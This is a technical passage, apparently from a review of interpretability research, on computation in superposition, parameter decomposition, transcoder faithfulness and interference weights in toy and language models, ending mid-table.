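In the second row, a shared neuron responds only if it also happens to connect to the unrelated feature, as one in ten do. If the number of active features and the tolerable error stay fixed, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m.

Computing with features still takes more neurons than storing them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024), the inputs and outputs are themselves in superposition, and computing m pairwise ANDs takes about √m log m neurons, whereas storing m features can take as few as log m.

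Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes every AND readable. Finding an AND with a linear probe therefore does not show that training put it there.

### Splitting weights instead of activations

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, wanted a network with shared neurons as a test for parameter decomposition. A sparse autoencoder splits a network's activations into parts, while parameter decomposition splits its weights. It writes the full list of weights θ as a sum of components, each as long as θ itself:

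θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

In their version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the components should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be simple, meaning it involves few layers and few independent directions. For each batch of inputs, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It keeps the components with the largest effects and trains them to reproduce the network's output without the rest.

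The correct decomposition of the 2022 toy model is known. A network that stores five features in two dimensions uses a column of its weight matrix W only when the matching feature is active, so W should split into five components, one for each column. A standard factorisation such as singular value decomposition could return at most two components. APD found components that point in almost exactly the right directions but are about 11% too short.

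The harder test used a network that Braun and colleagues designed for the purpose. It has 100 input features, each usually zero and otherwise uniform between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix W_E gives each feature a direction in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads from this stream and adds its output to it, and the network then reads each feature's value along its original direction. The target is

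y_i = x_i + ReLU(x_i)

The residual stream already carries x_i, so the neurons only have to supply the ReLU.

Without sharing, the best plan is to give 50 features a neuron each and ignore the other 50. When an ignored feature is active, the squared error is ReLU(x)². This is zero for negative x and averages 1/3 for positive x, so the overall average is 1/6. Half of the features are ignored, which makes the loss per active feature

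1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12 ≈ 0.0833

The trained network reached about 0.06. It also treated all 100 features alike and spread each over several neurons, so it seemed to be computing 100 functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues weren't sure that this was computation in superposition, because they suspected the network's method depended too little on sparsity. Their experiments were inconclusive, so they gave it a separate name, compressed computation.

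### The mixing matrix

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual stream. The 100 random feature directions are only nearly at right angles. If the rows of W_E are these directions, the stream returns W_E W_Eᵀ x instead of x, and the neurons have to make up the difference. Their real target is therefore

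ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − W_E W_Eᵀ

The diagonal of M is zero, and its other entries are random numbers with a typical size of 1/√1000, or about 0.03. So each active feature adds a small amount to the targets of the other 99.

This makes the task easier. Without M, the correct outputs for inputs with a single active feature of value 1 are 100 perpendicular vectors of length 1. The layer's output is always a combination of 50 fixed vectors, one for each neuron, so it stays within a 50-dimensional space, which can capture at most half of the correct outputs' total squared length. Averaged over input values, the missing half gives a loss of 1/12, the same as the loss from ignoring 50 features. So without M, no choice of weights can beat the baseline on squared error when one feature is active at a time.

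With M, the arrows are no longer at right angles, and a well-chosen 50-dimensional space captures more than half of their squared length. If we count negative inputs too, the lowest possible loss for random directions in 1,000 dimensions falls to about 0.057, just below the trained network's loss of 0.06.

Bhagat and colleagues tested the explanation by training a plain layer directly on ReLU(x) + Mx, which let them vary M. At M = 0 the network did no better than the baseline. As M grew, the loss at first fell almost in proportion, then rose again once M was large. A random symmetric matrix worked almost exactly as well as one derived from W_E.

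To check whether M only helped training find a good solution that would then work without it, they trained a network with M and then continued its training on clean targets. Its loss immediately rose to the baseline or above.

The weights also suggest that the gain came from M. The neurons' directions lay mostly in the 50-dimensional space spanned by the eigenvectors of M with positive eigenvalues. Weights constructed from a factorisation of M, without any training, also beat the baseline. Bhagat and colleagues didn't fully work out the trained network's algorithm, hence the "probably" in their title, but the gain disappeared at M = 0, which is strong evidence on its own.

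### The repaired network

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, the latter of whom had worked on both earlier papers, made two changes in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026). They removed the residual connection, which sets M to zero, and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. Removing the residual connection wasn't enough, since a network trained on squared error still learned half the features and ignored the rest. With every larger exponent they tried, from 2.5 to 8, the network learned all 100 features about equally well. The standard deviation of the error across features, divided by its mean, was 0.999 for squared error and at most 0.046 for the larger exponents.

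An idealised case shows the effect of the exponent. Suppose 50 neurons serve 100 features equally, and a feature with value 1 produces g at its own output. A theorem in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) implies that the squared errors on the other 99 outputs sum to at least g². At best, each error has size g/√99.

| Solution | Sum of squared errors | Sum of fourth powers |
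|---|---|---|
| Compute 50 features, ignore 50 (average) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share equally, g = 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Share equally, g = 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.006 |

With squared error, equal sharing can at best match the loss from ignoring half the features. The fourth power penalizes one large error much more than many small ones, so sharing gives a much lower loss, and the best value of g is about 0.82. The trained network's outputs were about 0.81 times the correct values. Its loss was about 28 times lower than the baseline's on data with an average of two active features.

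On total squared error, the measure by which the original network seemed to succeed, the repaired network does worse than one that ignores half the features (last row of the table). It computes all 100 functions approximately and makes small errors on many outputs that should be zero. I think this still counts as computation in superposition, because the theory always allowed for some error. But whether 50 neurons can compute 100 functions depends on which errors you accept.

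Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out most of the mechanism. The input weights cluster around two values, 0.34 and −0.02. The large weights connect each feature to a "codeword" of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, which is roughly the best linear way to undo them. In one test, they put the activation values that one feature produces on another feature's codeword. For every pair with codewords of equal length, the second feature had the strongest output, so the set of active neurons identifies the feature.

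Given the codewords, three numbers describe the network fairly well: one value for all the large input weights, one for all the small ones, and a scale for the output. A network built from this description has 1.13 times the trained network's loss. Replacing the learned codewords with artificial ones of five neurons each, arranged to overlap as little as possible, gives 1.12 times the loss, while random codewords give 1.9 times. The choice of codewords therefore hardly matters as long as they overlap little. The remaining difference from the trained network's loss comes from variation among individual weights, which the paper explains only in part.

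Borobia and colleagues found a similar effect of the loss in a separate set of 400 small networks. They compared the interference in each network's code with the theoretical minimum for its size. Interference was 19 to 32 times the minimum after training on squared error, and 1.0002 times the minimum after training on the fourth power of the error. But random codes also came within 0.05% of the minimum, so a value this low doesn't show that training produced an unusually good arrangement.

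### Other solutions that training finds

Training doesn't always produce sparse codewords. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks with 1,000 neurons to compute the AND of all 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, three of which were active at a time. Hänni and colleagues had proposed a sparse construction, but in the trained networks every neuron responded to every input, with a weight close to one of two values, typically in the ratio of 0.1 to −0.25.

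For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, their outputs are:

| Inputs | Weights 0.1, 0.1 | Weights 0.1, −0.25 | Weights −0.25, 0.1 | Weights −0.25, −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last groups, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0, 1, which is the AND. Other active inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over many neurons. According to Newgas's approximate analysis, this dense circuit is more accurate than the sparse one when few inputs are active. It is also difficult for any method that looks for a small set of relevant neurons, because every neuron contributes to every output. Newgas suggests it as a testbed for circuit-finding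 tools because its structure is new and simple.

*Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) used a task with less emphasis on exact values. The network receives a weighted mixture of a few tokens and has to give each of them the same probability, whatever its weight. The solution resembles a Bloom filter, a data structure that assigns each item a few positions in a list and records a set by marking all its items' positions. If two tokens have positions {1, 4, 7} and {2, 4, 9}, the record is {1, 2, 4, 7, 9}. A third token at {1, 2, 9} would then wrongly appear to be present.

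The trained network occasionally made this kind of mistake, and in the example Gibson examined, the marked positions covered those of the wrongly included token. The pattern of large weights into the neurons also exactly matched the pattern of weights out of them. Gibson's account is still incomplete because it doesn't explain why the probabilities are as equal as they are.

A network can also handle more items than it has neurons without superposition. One toy task is to recognise eight athletes from their first and last names. A handcrafted solution uses six neurons, each of which responds to four of the athletes, and accepts a name if three neurons respond. When researchers trained a six-neuron network on the task, only some of its neurons worked this way. Others gave each first name a score and the matching last name the opposite score, such as +1 for "Babe" and −1 for "Ruth", or +2 for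 "Peyton" and −2 for "Manning", so only a correct pair adds up to zero.

Two neurons are enough to detect a nonzero total, by the same identity that gives the absolute value. They can therefore memorise any number of pairs, as long as no name appears in more than one pair. Someone who only counted the names and neurons might well have mistaken this for computation in superposition.

### What the decomposition results still show

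The original compressed-computation network was meant to exhibit computation in superposition, but it did not. Its neurons were polysemantic, it treated all features alike, and it beat an apparently suitable baseline. These results did not establish computation in superposition, because the baseline was calculated for a task without M. The decisive check was to remove M and see whether the network still beat the baseline. Researchers could have done this before using the network to judge a decomposition method.

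Some of the decomposition results don't depend on why the network performed well. Braun and colleagues disabled half of APD's components at random. The output changed little if they kept the components for the active features, and much more if they disabled those too. This result still holds because it concerns how the network's weights can be divided. The results on the 2022 model are also unaffected.

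Even so, both APD and its successor split the input weights into 100 parts, one for each feature. A method could find these parts whether or not the layer was computing 100 functions, because in any layer that reads 100 sparse features, an active feature uses only its own set of input weights.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced the successor, a method of the same name (SPD). SPD splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices and learns to predict which of them matter on a given input. It then weakens the others by random amounts and trains the rank-one matrices so that the network's output stays the same.

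APD split the output weights into about 100 components, while SPD split them into pieces that were active together and seemed to form a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that APD was wrong, probably because the number of active components was badly chosen. But they had at first been unsure which answer was correct, and they decided largely from SPD's own results. So besides the problem with M, the testbed lacked an agreed answer for half of its weights.

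The repaired network would be a better test. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim announced in July 2026 that they would use it to test parameter decomposition, but no results appear to have been published by early December. Researchers have moved on to language models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that when a newer method randomly weakened the pieces it judged unimportant, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84. The paper estimates that a model trained with 27% of the computing power would have the same loss. It treats good reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for finding the real mechanisms, and there is no list of known mechanisms in a language model to check the results against.

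The repaired network has such a list for its input weights, which should split into 100 codewords. The right answer for its output weights is less clear, because they form a pseudoinverse that depends on all the codewords at once. Researchers would need to decide in advance whether a correct decomposition should divide it.

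## Replacement models that match outputs by a different mechanism

Parameter decomposition divides a network's own weights into parts. A more common way to trace circuits in language models is to train a simpler replacement for part of the network and study that instead. Toy models show how the replacement can give the right outputs but compute them differently.

### Describing activations and replacing a computation

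The latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are awkward for tracing circuits. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains that they are typically combinations of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so following one latent's effect through an MLP layer means accounting for all those neurons. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the whole layer. It has the same form as an SAE, but it is trained to predict the layer's output from its input. Its latents affect latents in later transcoders through fixed weights. If an earlier latent has value z and decoder direction d, and a later one has encoder direction e, the earlier latent adds z(d · e) to the later one's input along the direct path.

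*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) argues that researchers underestimated how much changed when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what a set of activations contains. If its latents are interpretable and reconstruct the activations, that description is useful even if the network computes with different features. A transcoder also describes how a layer computes its output from its input, and that description can be wrong even when the transcoder predicts every output accurately.

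A transcoder can use a different mechanism from the layer it replaces, even within a single nonlinear step, but having to match the layer's output after that step limits how far the two can diverge. Olah compares this limit to sorting algorithms, where two that must hold the same data in memory after every step are probably the same algorithm.

### A latent that memorises one input

The true network in Olah's toy model computes the absolute value of each input, using one ReLU neuron for positive values and one for negative values. Each input x_i is usually zero and otherwise uniform between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the right latents, ReLU(x_i) and ReLU(−x_i).

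Olah then made a fixed fraction of the training inputs identical to one point:

p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

The transcoder developed an extra latent that responds to p and outputs p:

y += p · ReLU(c p · x − b)

where c and b are learned constants. The latents for the first three inputs also changed, so that they were no longer active on p. The true network treats p like any other input, so the extra latent corresponds to nothing in it.

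In a simplified version of this failure, the memorising latent is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). ReLU(x₁) becomes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), and ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(x₃) change in the same way.

| First three inputs | True output | Output with the memorising latent | Active latents, faithful / memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 / 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 / 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 / 0 |
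| 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 / 0 |

Both versions are right in the first two rows, which are common in the training data. The memorising version fails in the last two, which are rare when inputs are sparse.

The latent appears only if the transcoder's training set contains a repeated input p and training rewards sparse activations. If each active latent adds λ to the loss and p makes up a fraction r of the data, using one latent for p instead of three saves 2λr on average. That saving has to outweigh the extra errors on other inputs. Olah's experiments fit this account, since the amount of memorisation depended on the product of the repetition rate and the strength of the sparsity penalty. Repeating p in 5% of the data was enough to produce the latent.

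Language models memorise some of the many passages that are repeated in text, so a transcoder latent that responds only to a particular software licence may be faithful. Its activations alone can't show whether the language model memorised the licence or only the transcoder did.

### Matching the Jacobian

The two mechanisms respond differently to small changes in the input. If the input is p and we raise x₁ by 0.1, the true network raises only its first output by 0.1. In the simplified version, the memorising latent raises the first three outputs by 0.1 each, because it treats the three inputs as a unit.

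The Jacobian J is the matrix that records these responses, with the derivative of output i with respect to input j in row i and column j. For a ReLU layer, it is the sum over active neurons of each neuron's output weights times its input weights. It stays the same if you reorder the neurons, or double a neuron's input weights and bias and halve its output weights. Olah therefore treats it as a natural summary of a layer's mechanism, and proposes adding a penalty to the transcoder's loss:

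‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. Computing full Jacobians would be very expensive. But for a random vector v whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ‖Av‖² equals the sum of the squared entries of A. Training can therefore compare J_MLP v with J_transcoder v for random choices of v, which is cheap.

In the toy model, this penalty removed the memorising latent, though the latents for the first three inputs remained slightly distorted. Training also produced latents with large weights and very negative biases, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage because they are barely active, even though they have a large effect on the Jacobian. Olah reduced the problem with a penalty closer to a count of active latents.

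Superposition is a more serious limit on Jacobian matching. Suppose a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features. When that feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for the feature itself and nine small ones for the other things those neurons help to represent. (The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions.) A transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would reproduce the effects of those other features as well as the mechanism. The match should therefore be less than perfect, but nobody knows by how much.

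### How closely transcoders match trained layers

Olah's counterexample shows that a transcoder can have low error without working like the layer it replaces. It can't show how often this happens with transcoders for language models, which has to be measured on networks trained on text.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. Each layer's output is then a sum of eight known vectors, one for each active neuron. A transcoder with the same width, sparsity and form could in principle have copied the layer exactly.

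| Method | Prediction error (normalised) | Average similarity to the true output vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |
| SAE | 0.038 | 0.465 |

The transcoder did better than the SAE on both measures, and this held at other sparsity levels and in two other architectures. It predicted the output to within about 1% but only partly recovered the vectors. Random vectors would score about 0.24 here. The average gives neurons that are almost never active the same weight as neurons that are often active, so some of the shortfall probably comes from neurons that hardly affect the output.

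In ordinary language models, the true features are unknown, but we can still measure the Jacobian. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that the Jacobian of a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the original layer's Jacobian. Nearly all of the similarity came from latents that closely copied individual neurons. Those latents alone also reached about 0.3, while the rest reached only about 0.05. Superposition would lower any transcoder's similarity score, but it doesn't obviously explain the difference between these two groups of latents.

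The latents that copied neurons were also more likely to reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a second transcoder from another random start. Of 32,000 latents, about 9,800 had a close match in the second run, and 7,600 of those copied neurons. Increasing the width to a million latents raised the number with a close match to only 22,000.

A replacement that reconstructs a layer's output more accurately doesn't necessarily preserve the whole model's predictions better. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only each layer's most active neurons and trained a linear map to correct the result. This replacement reconstructed the layer's output less accurately than transcoders did, but it kept the language model's predictions closer to the originals. Some of what a transcoder captures therefore seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour. The transcoders' one clear advantage was in representing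 specific two-word phrases that hardly any single neuron picked out.

Larger transcoders may even be less faithful. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, found that the similarity between Jacobians fell as transcoders for an 18-layer model grew. One constraint is that each active latent adds a matrix of rank one to the Jacobian, so a transcoder with 50 active latents has a Jacobian of rank at most 50, whatever the rank of the layer's own. They propose replacing the layer with a sum of small linear maps instead:

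f(x) = Σ φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x

Here φ is a nonlinear function that determines whether map t is active, and U_t V_t is a matrix of limited rank. A few active maps can produce a high-rank Jacobian. These replacements had more accurate Jacobians than transcoders with the same number of active units, although the results are preliminary and some of the maps are hard to interpret.

A transcoder's form can hide part of how a model adds numbers. Lindsey and colleagues report that transcoders split addition into "lookup table" latents for particular cases, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. This description is accurate in a sense, but it misses the circular structure that other researchers have found. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues had linked to addition in Llama-3.1-8B. Three public transcoders contained latents that matched these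 neurons, and removing those latents' contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Weaker latents also wrote to the same part of the activation space but had little causal effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of training.

### Transcoders that span several layers

Tracing a circuit with one transcoder per layer can produce long chains of near-duplicates. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the example of a prompt about Copenhagen, for which the circuit contained a path of seven steps made up entirely of "Copenhagen" latents. Their solution is the cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads from one layer and can write to the output of that layer and all later ones:

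ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(k→ℓ) a^k

where ŷ^ℓ is the predicted output of layer ℓ, the sum runs over layers k up to ℓ, and a^k holds the values of the latents that read from layer k. This shortened the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

Shortening the circuit can also remove real steps. In the per-layer circuit, the "Copenhagen" latents activate a "Denmark" latent, and the two kinds then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer circuit doesn't show this reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues note that if the language model really has such a loop, the cross-layer transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful.

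Matching outputs can't show that the replacement models built by Ameisen and colleagues use the original model's mechanism, partly because their method guarantees the match. When their largest cross-layer transcoder replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of a set of moderately difficult prompts. To study a particular prompt, they add the remaining errors back in and hold the attention patterns fixed, so the outputs match exactly. They then test faithfulness by pushing the activations along a latent's direction in both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over subsequent layers.

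### A two-step computation rewritten as one step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a study presented in 2026, tests the concern on a network with hand-written weights. The network has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and reports whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer compares the members of each pair:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

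g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a differs from b, either e or f is 1, and g and h do the same for the other pair. The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 only if both pairs differ. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any latent in the second layer. Its first-layer latents formed a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. A simplified version of the table has one latent for each combination of inputs that should give 1:

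i = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(−a + b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(−a + b − c + d − 3)

Ordinary per-layer transcoders also gave perfect reconstructions, but their second-layer latents read only e, f, g and h, as the original neuron does.

The sparsity penalty is lower for the shortcut. For the input a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1, the values of e, g and i are all 1. Per-layer transcoders need at least two active latents, one to write e and g and one to write i. Their decoder vectors have lengths √2 and 1, which add up to about 2.41. A single cross-layer latent can write all three values with a combined decoder vector of length √3, or about 1.73. The penalty used by Ameisen and colleagues increases with this combined length, so it is smaller for the cross-layer latent. If training limits only the number of active latents, writing to additional layers does not count toward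 the limit.

The network in this example is as artificial as Olah's and has only 16 possible inputs. A lookup table may be impractical for the far larger range of inputs a language model receives, so the study looked for signs of the same shortcut in trained language models.

- **GPT-2 small.** In a cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained together in the same way had roughly equal numbers throughout.
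- **Gemma 2 2B.** Nearly all the contributions to the output in cross-layer circuits came from the first two layers, while in per-layer circuits they built up steadily. The two kinds of transcoder came from different teams, so some of the difference may be due to how they were trained.
- **The MIT software licence.** Per-layer transcoders for Gemma had latents that respond to lists of present-tense verbs and help the model to predict "sell" in the licence. These latents were active on 11 of 20 other prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". In an invented licence, it shifted the predictions from present-tense verbs towards forms such as "publishing" and "printing". The researchers found no counterpart in the cross-layer circuit, which looked like pure memorisation.

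The licence example is the most informative because it includes an intervention on the language model. The intervention shows that the verb direction affects the prediction, so a circuit without it is probably incomplete. But nobody knows the true circuit, and according to the study, some of the intermediate steps might be artifacts of the per-layer transcoders. The uneven numbers of active latents are weaker evidence because they could also arise if many features persist from early layers to late ones, a pattern that cross-layer transcoders are meant to capture.

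Shabalin and Piotrowski report a similarly ambiguous result. In two public cross-layer transcoders, the latents that wrote most to later layers were the least like individual neurons. They take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that several layers really compute together would also have strong cross-layer connections and match no single neuron.

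### Whether the difference matters if the outputs agree

In public discussion of the Boolean example, one commenter asked for inputs on which the original and the replacement give different answers, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. The commenter held that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. One of the researchers replied that two methods of multiplication can agree on every pair of numbers and still be different methods.

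The simplified lookup table supports the reply because it gives exactly the same answer as the original network for all inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions. The commenter's test would therefore show no difference in that range. The trained transcoder used eight latents rather than four and might not match the original network as closely. We can tell the two mechanisms apart by intervening on e. If we set e to zero between the layers on the input above, the original network's answer changes from 1 to 0, while the lookup table's answer stays at 1 because it doesn't depend on e. Anyone who plans to edit a model's activations or monitor an intermediate step needs to know which mechanism the model uses.

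Another commenter objected that a single layer could compute the same function, and that the licence example might show only that the transcoder missed one feature. The first point is true, but this network uses two layers. The second is harder to dismiss, since the study has one detailed case from a language model and an argument that there should be more. As a remedy, the study suggests penalising each layer's decoder vector separately. This is unproven, and a commenter who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active latents were spread across layers.

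### Simplifications that fail on new inputs

Earlier work had tested simplified descriptions on unfamiliar data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers to close brackets in the right order. The data had 20 kinds of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The second layer selects which earlier bracket to attend to by comparing vectors called keys and queries. Friedman and colleagues compressed these vectors into fewer dimensions, using directions computed from 1,000 training sequences, and ran the simplified network.

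On bracket patterns seen in training, four dimensions were enough for the simplified network to match the original's predictions nearly every time. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. The strongest directions seemed to capture coarse properties, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but to lose finer distinctions that the network needed for harder cases.

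A different simplification instead made the network appear to generalise better than it does. Friedman and colleagues made the second layer put all its attention on the highest-scoring bracket. The simplified version matched the original on everything except brackets nested deeper than in training, where it did slightly better than the original's accuracy of about 75%.

A similar gap appeared in four-layer models trained on Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. For words that had appeared earlier in the code, simplifying one head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. But Java code with deeper nesting produced no clear gap, so a new kind of input doesn't always expose a problem.

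These models are small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time. But the test works on any network, because it compares a replacement with the original and doesn't require anyone to know the right mechanism. If a replacement fails on new inputs, that is good evidence against it, but passing is weaker evidence in its favor, as the Boolean lookup table shows.

### Connections that serve no function

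Even a replacement model with exactly the right features would not make a network's circuits easy to read from its weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that when features share dimensions, the connections between them also share weights. This creates many interference weights, which connect features but serve no purpose.

In the 2022 toy model, three features can lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. The effective weights between them, WᵀW, are then 1 from each feature to itself and −1/2 from each feature to each of the others. The network's task is only to copy each feature, and the copies would be perfect if the −1/2 weights could be set to zero. But someone who read the weights as a circuit would conclude that every feature inhibits the other two.

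Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference weights. One compares the observed weights with the ideal weights the network would have without superposition. The other removes each weight in turn and counts it as interference if the loss does not increase. In a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the useful weights were similar in two networks trained from different random starts, while the interference weights were unrelated.

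Ignoring small weights does not reliably remove interference, because interference weights can be as large as useful ones. Olah and colleagues found this overlap in a harder toy model, where 128 features share 16 dimensions and have to influence one another as well as copy themselves. Language models appear to have the same overlap. Testing every weight separately is impractical at scale, since 10 million latents have 100 trillion possible connections.

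Circuits for a single prompt largely avoid this difficulty because they include only the latents active on that prompt. A general account of the model needs the weights themselves, and Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest ones made no sense. For a latent that promotes the names of games, most of the strongest connections were hard to interpret or unrelated to games. They obtained a more sensible list by adjusting the weight V_ij from latent i to latent j according to how often the two are active together:

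adjusted weight = V_ij × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

where a_i and a_j are the latents' activations and E is the average over the data. This removes connections between latents that are never active together, but some tiny weights become important simply because their latents often coincide.

The adjustment also hides inhibition. Ameisen and colleagues describe latents for familiar names that switch off a "can't answer" latent in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which helps explain when the model answers a question and when it declines. If the suppression always works, the "can't answer" latent is never active at the same time as the name latents, so the adjusted weight is zero and the filter discards the connection as if it were interference.

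## Which toy-model predictions hold in trained networks

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in trained networks and suggested it might also explain other behaviour, such as adversarial examples. Researchers have since looked for these effects in language models and image classifiers. Most of the evidence comes from indirect measures, several of which would give much the same result whether or not the prediction were true.

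### More features than dimensions

Some trained networks score more outputs than their final activation has dimensions. Each output has its own direction, so these directions can't all be at right angles. Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 dimensions (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*), and the image classifier ResNet-18 scores 1,000 classes from 512. But overlapping directions are only superposition if the network can also recover the features' values, and the number of outputs doesn't show how many features the earlier layers represent.

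The best early evidence about superposition in MLP layers came from sparse probing. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) trained classifiers to detect a property of the text from only k neurons, and varied k. One neuron is enough if it is dedicated to the property, but accuracy improves as k grows if several polysemantic neurons represent the property jointly. The study tested more than 100 properties on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, neurons tended to respond to many unrelated words and phrases, and a combination of neurons could pick out a phrase such as "social security" that no single neuron identified. Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to broader properties, such as whether the text is in French.

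This mixture of shared and dedicated neurons resembles what Elhage and colleagues saw when they added a ReLU to the toy model's hidden layer. It is weaker evidence that features outnumber dimensions, because a classifier tests for one named property at a time and doesn't show how many others there are. Features can also be spread over several neurons while at right angles to one another, in which case they can't outnumber the dimensions.

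Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to measure the total. They train an SAE on a layer and work out each latent's share, p_i, of all latent activation over a large sample. The effective number of features is then

F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

and the degree of superposition is F/N, where N is the number of neurons. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one latent has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. A rare or weak latent therefore adds little to the count.

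Before it was applied to language models, the measure F was tested on 100 toy models that compress 20 features into 5 neurons. F calculated from each toy model's weights had a correlation of 0.94 with F calculated from an SAE given only the activations. An older measure based on the size of the weights worked on the toy models directly but failed on the SAEs, where it gave values of 0.1 to 0.7 instead of 1 to 4. F also levelled off as the SAE was enlarged, provided the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty it kept growing, because the SAE split features into ever smaller pieces.

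They also compressed transformers that reverse or sort a sequence, including compiled ones whose program was known. As the available dimensions shrank, F/N rose from about 0.3 towards 1 and stopped there, and further compression ruined the network's performance. This fits the theory that superposition needs sparse features, since these tasks use most of their variables on every input.

In Pythia-70M, the measure was highest in an early MLP layer. The paper's text gives an effective count of 5,600 features for this layer, but a figure caption gives 10,000. These are about 11 and 20 times the number of dimensions, so by either count the layer appears to be deep in superposition.

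I wouldn't treat either figure as a count of features. By Dalili and Mahdavi's reasoning, an SAE might use 32 latents to cover a single circle in two dimensions. If the latents were equally active, F would be 32 and F/N would be 16, even though the layer holds one feature. Tests on the toy models can't reveal this error because all the features in those models are single directions. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare networks analysed in the same way.

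### A comparison of individual dimensions

In *The Signs Were Always There* (June 2026), Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang questioned whether language models are under the same pressure as the toy model. They looked only at whether each dimension of the residual stream is positive or negative, and represented a concept as a set of dimensions that usually have particular signs when the concept is present. In four models, this was enough to detect nearly all of 175 concepts, such as animals and professions, in single tokens.

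They then measured, in bits, how much the sign of one dimension reveals about the sign of another in language models and in replicas of the 2022 toy model. Two signs share one bit if they always agree and are positive as often as negative.

| Network | Dimensions | Features stored | Typical overlap between features | Average shared information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, tight | 5 | 16–17 | 0.33–0.35 | 0.043–0.071 |
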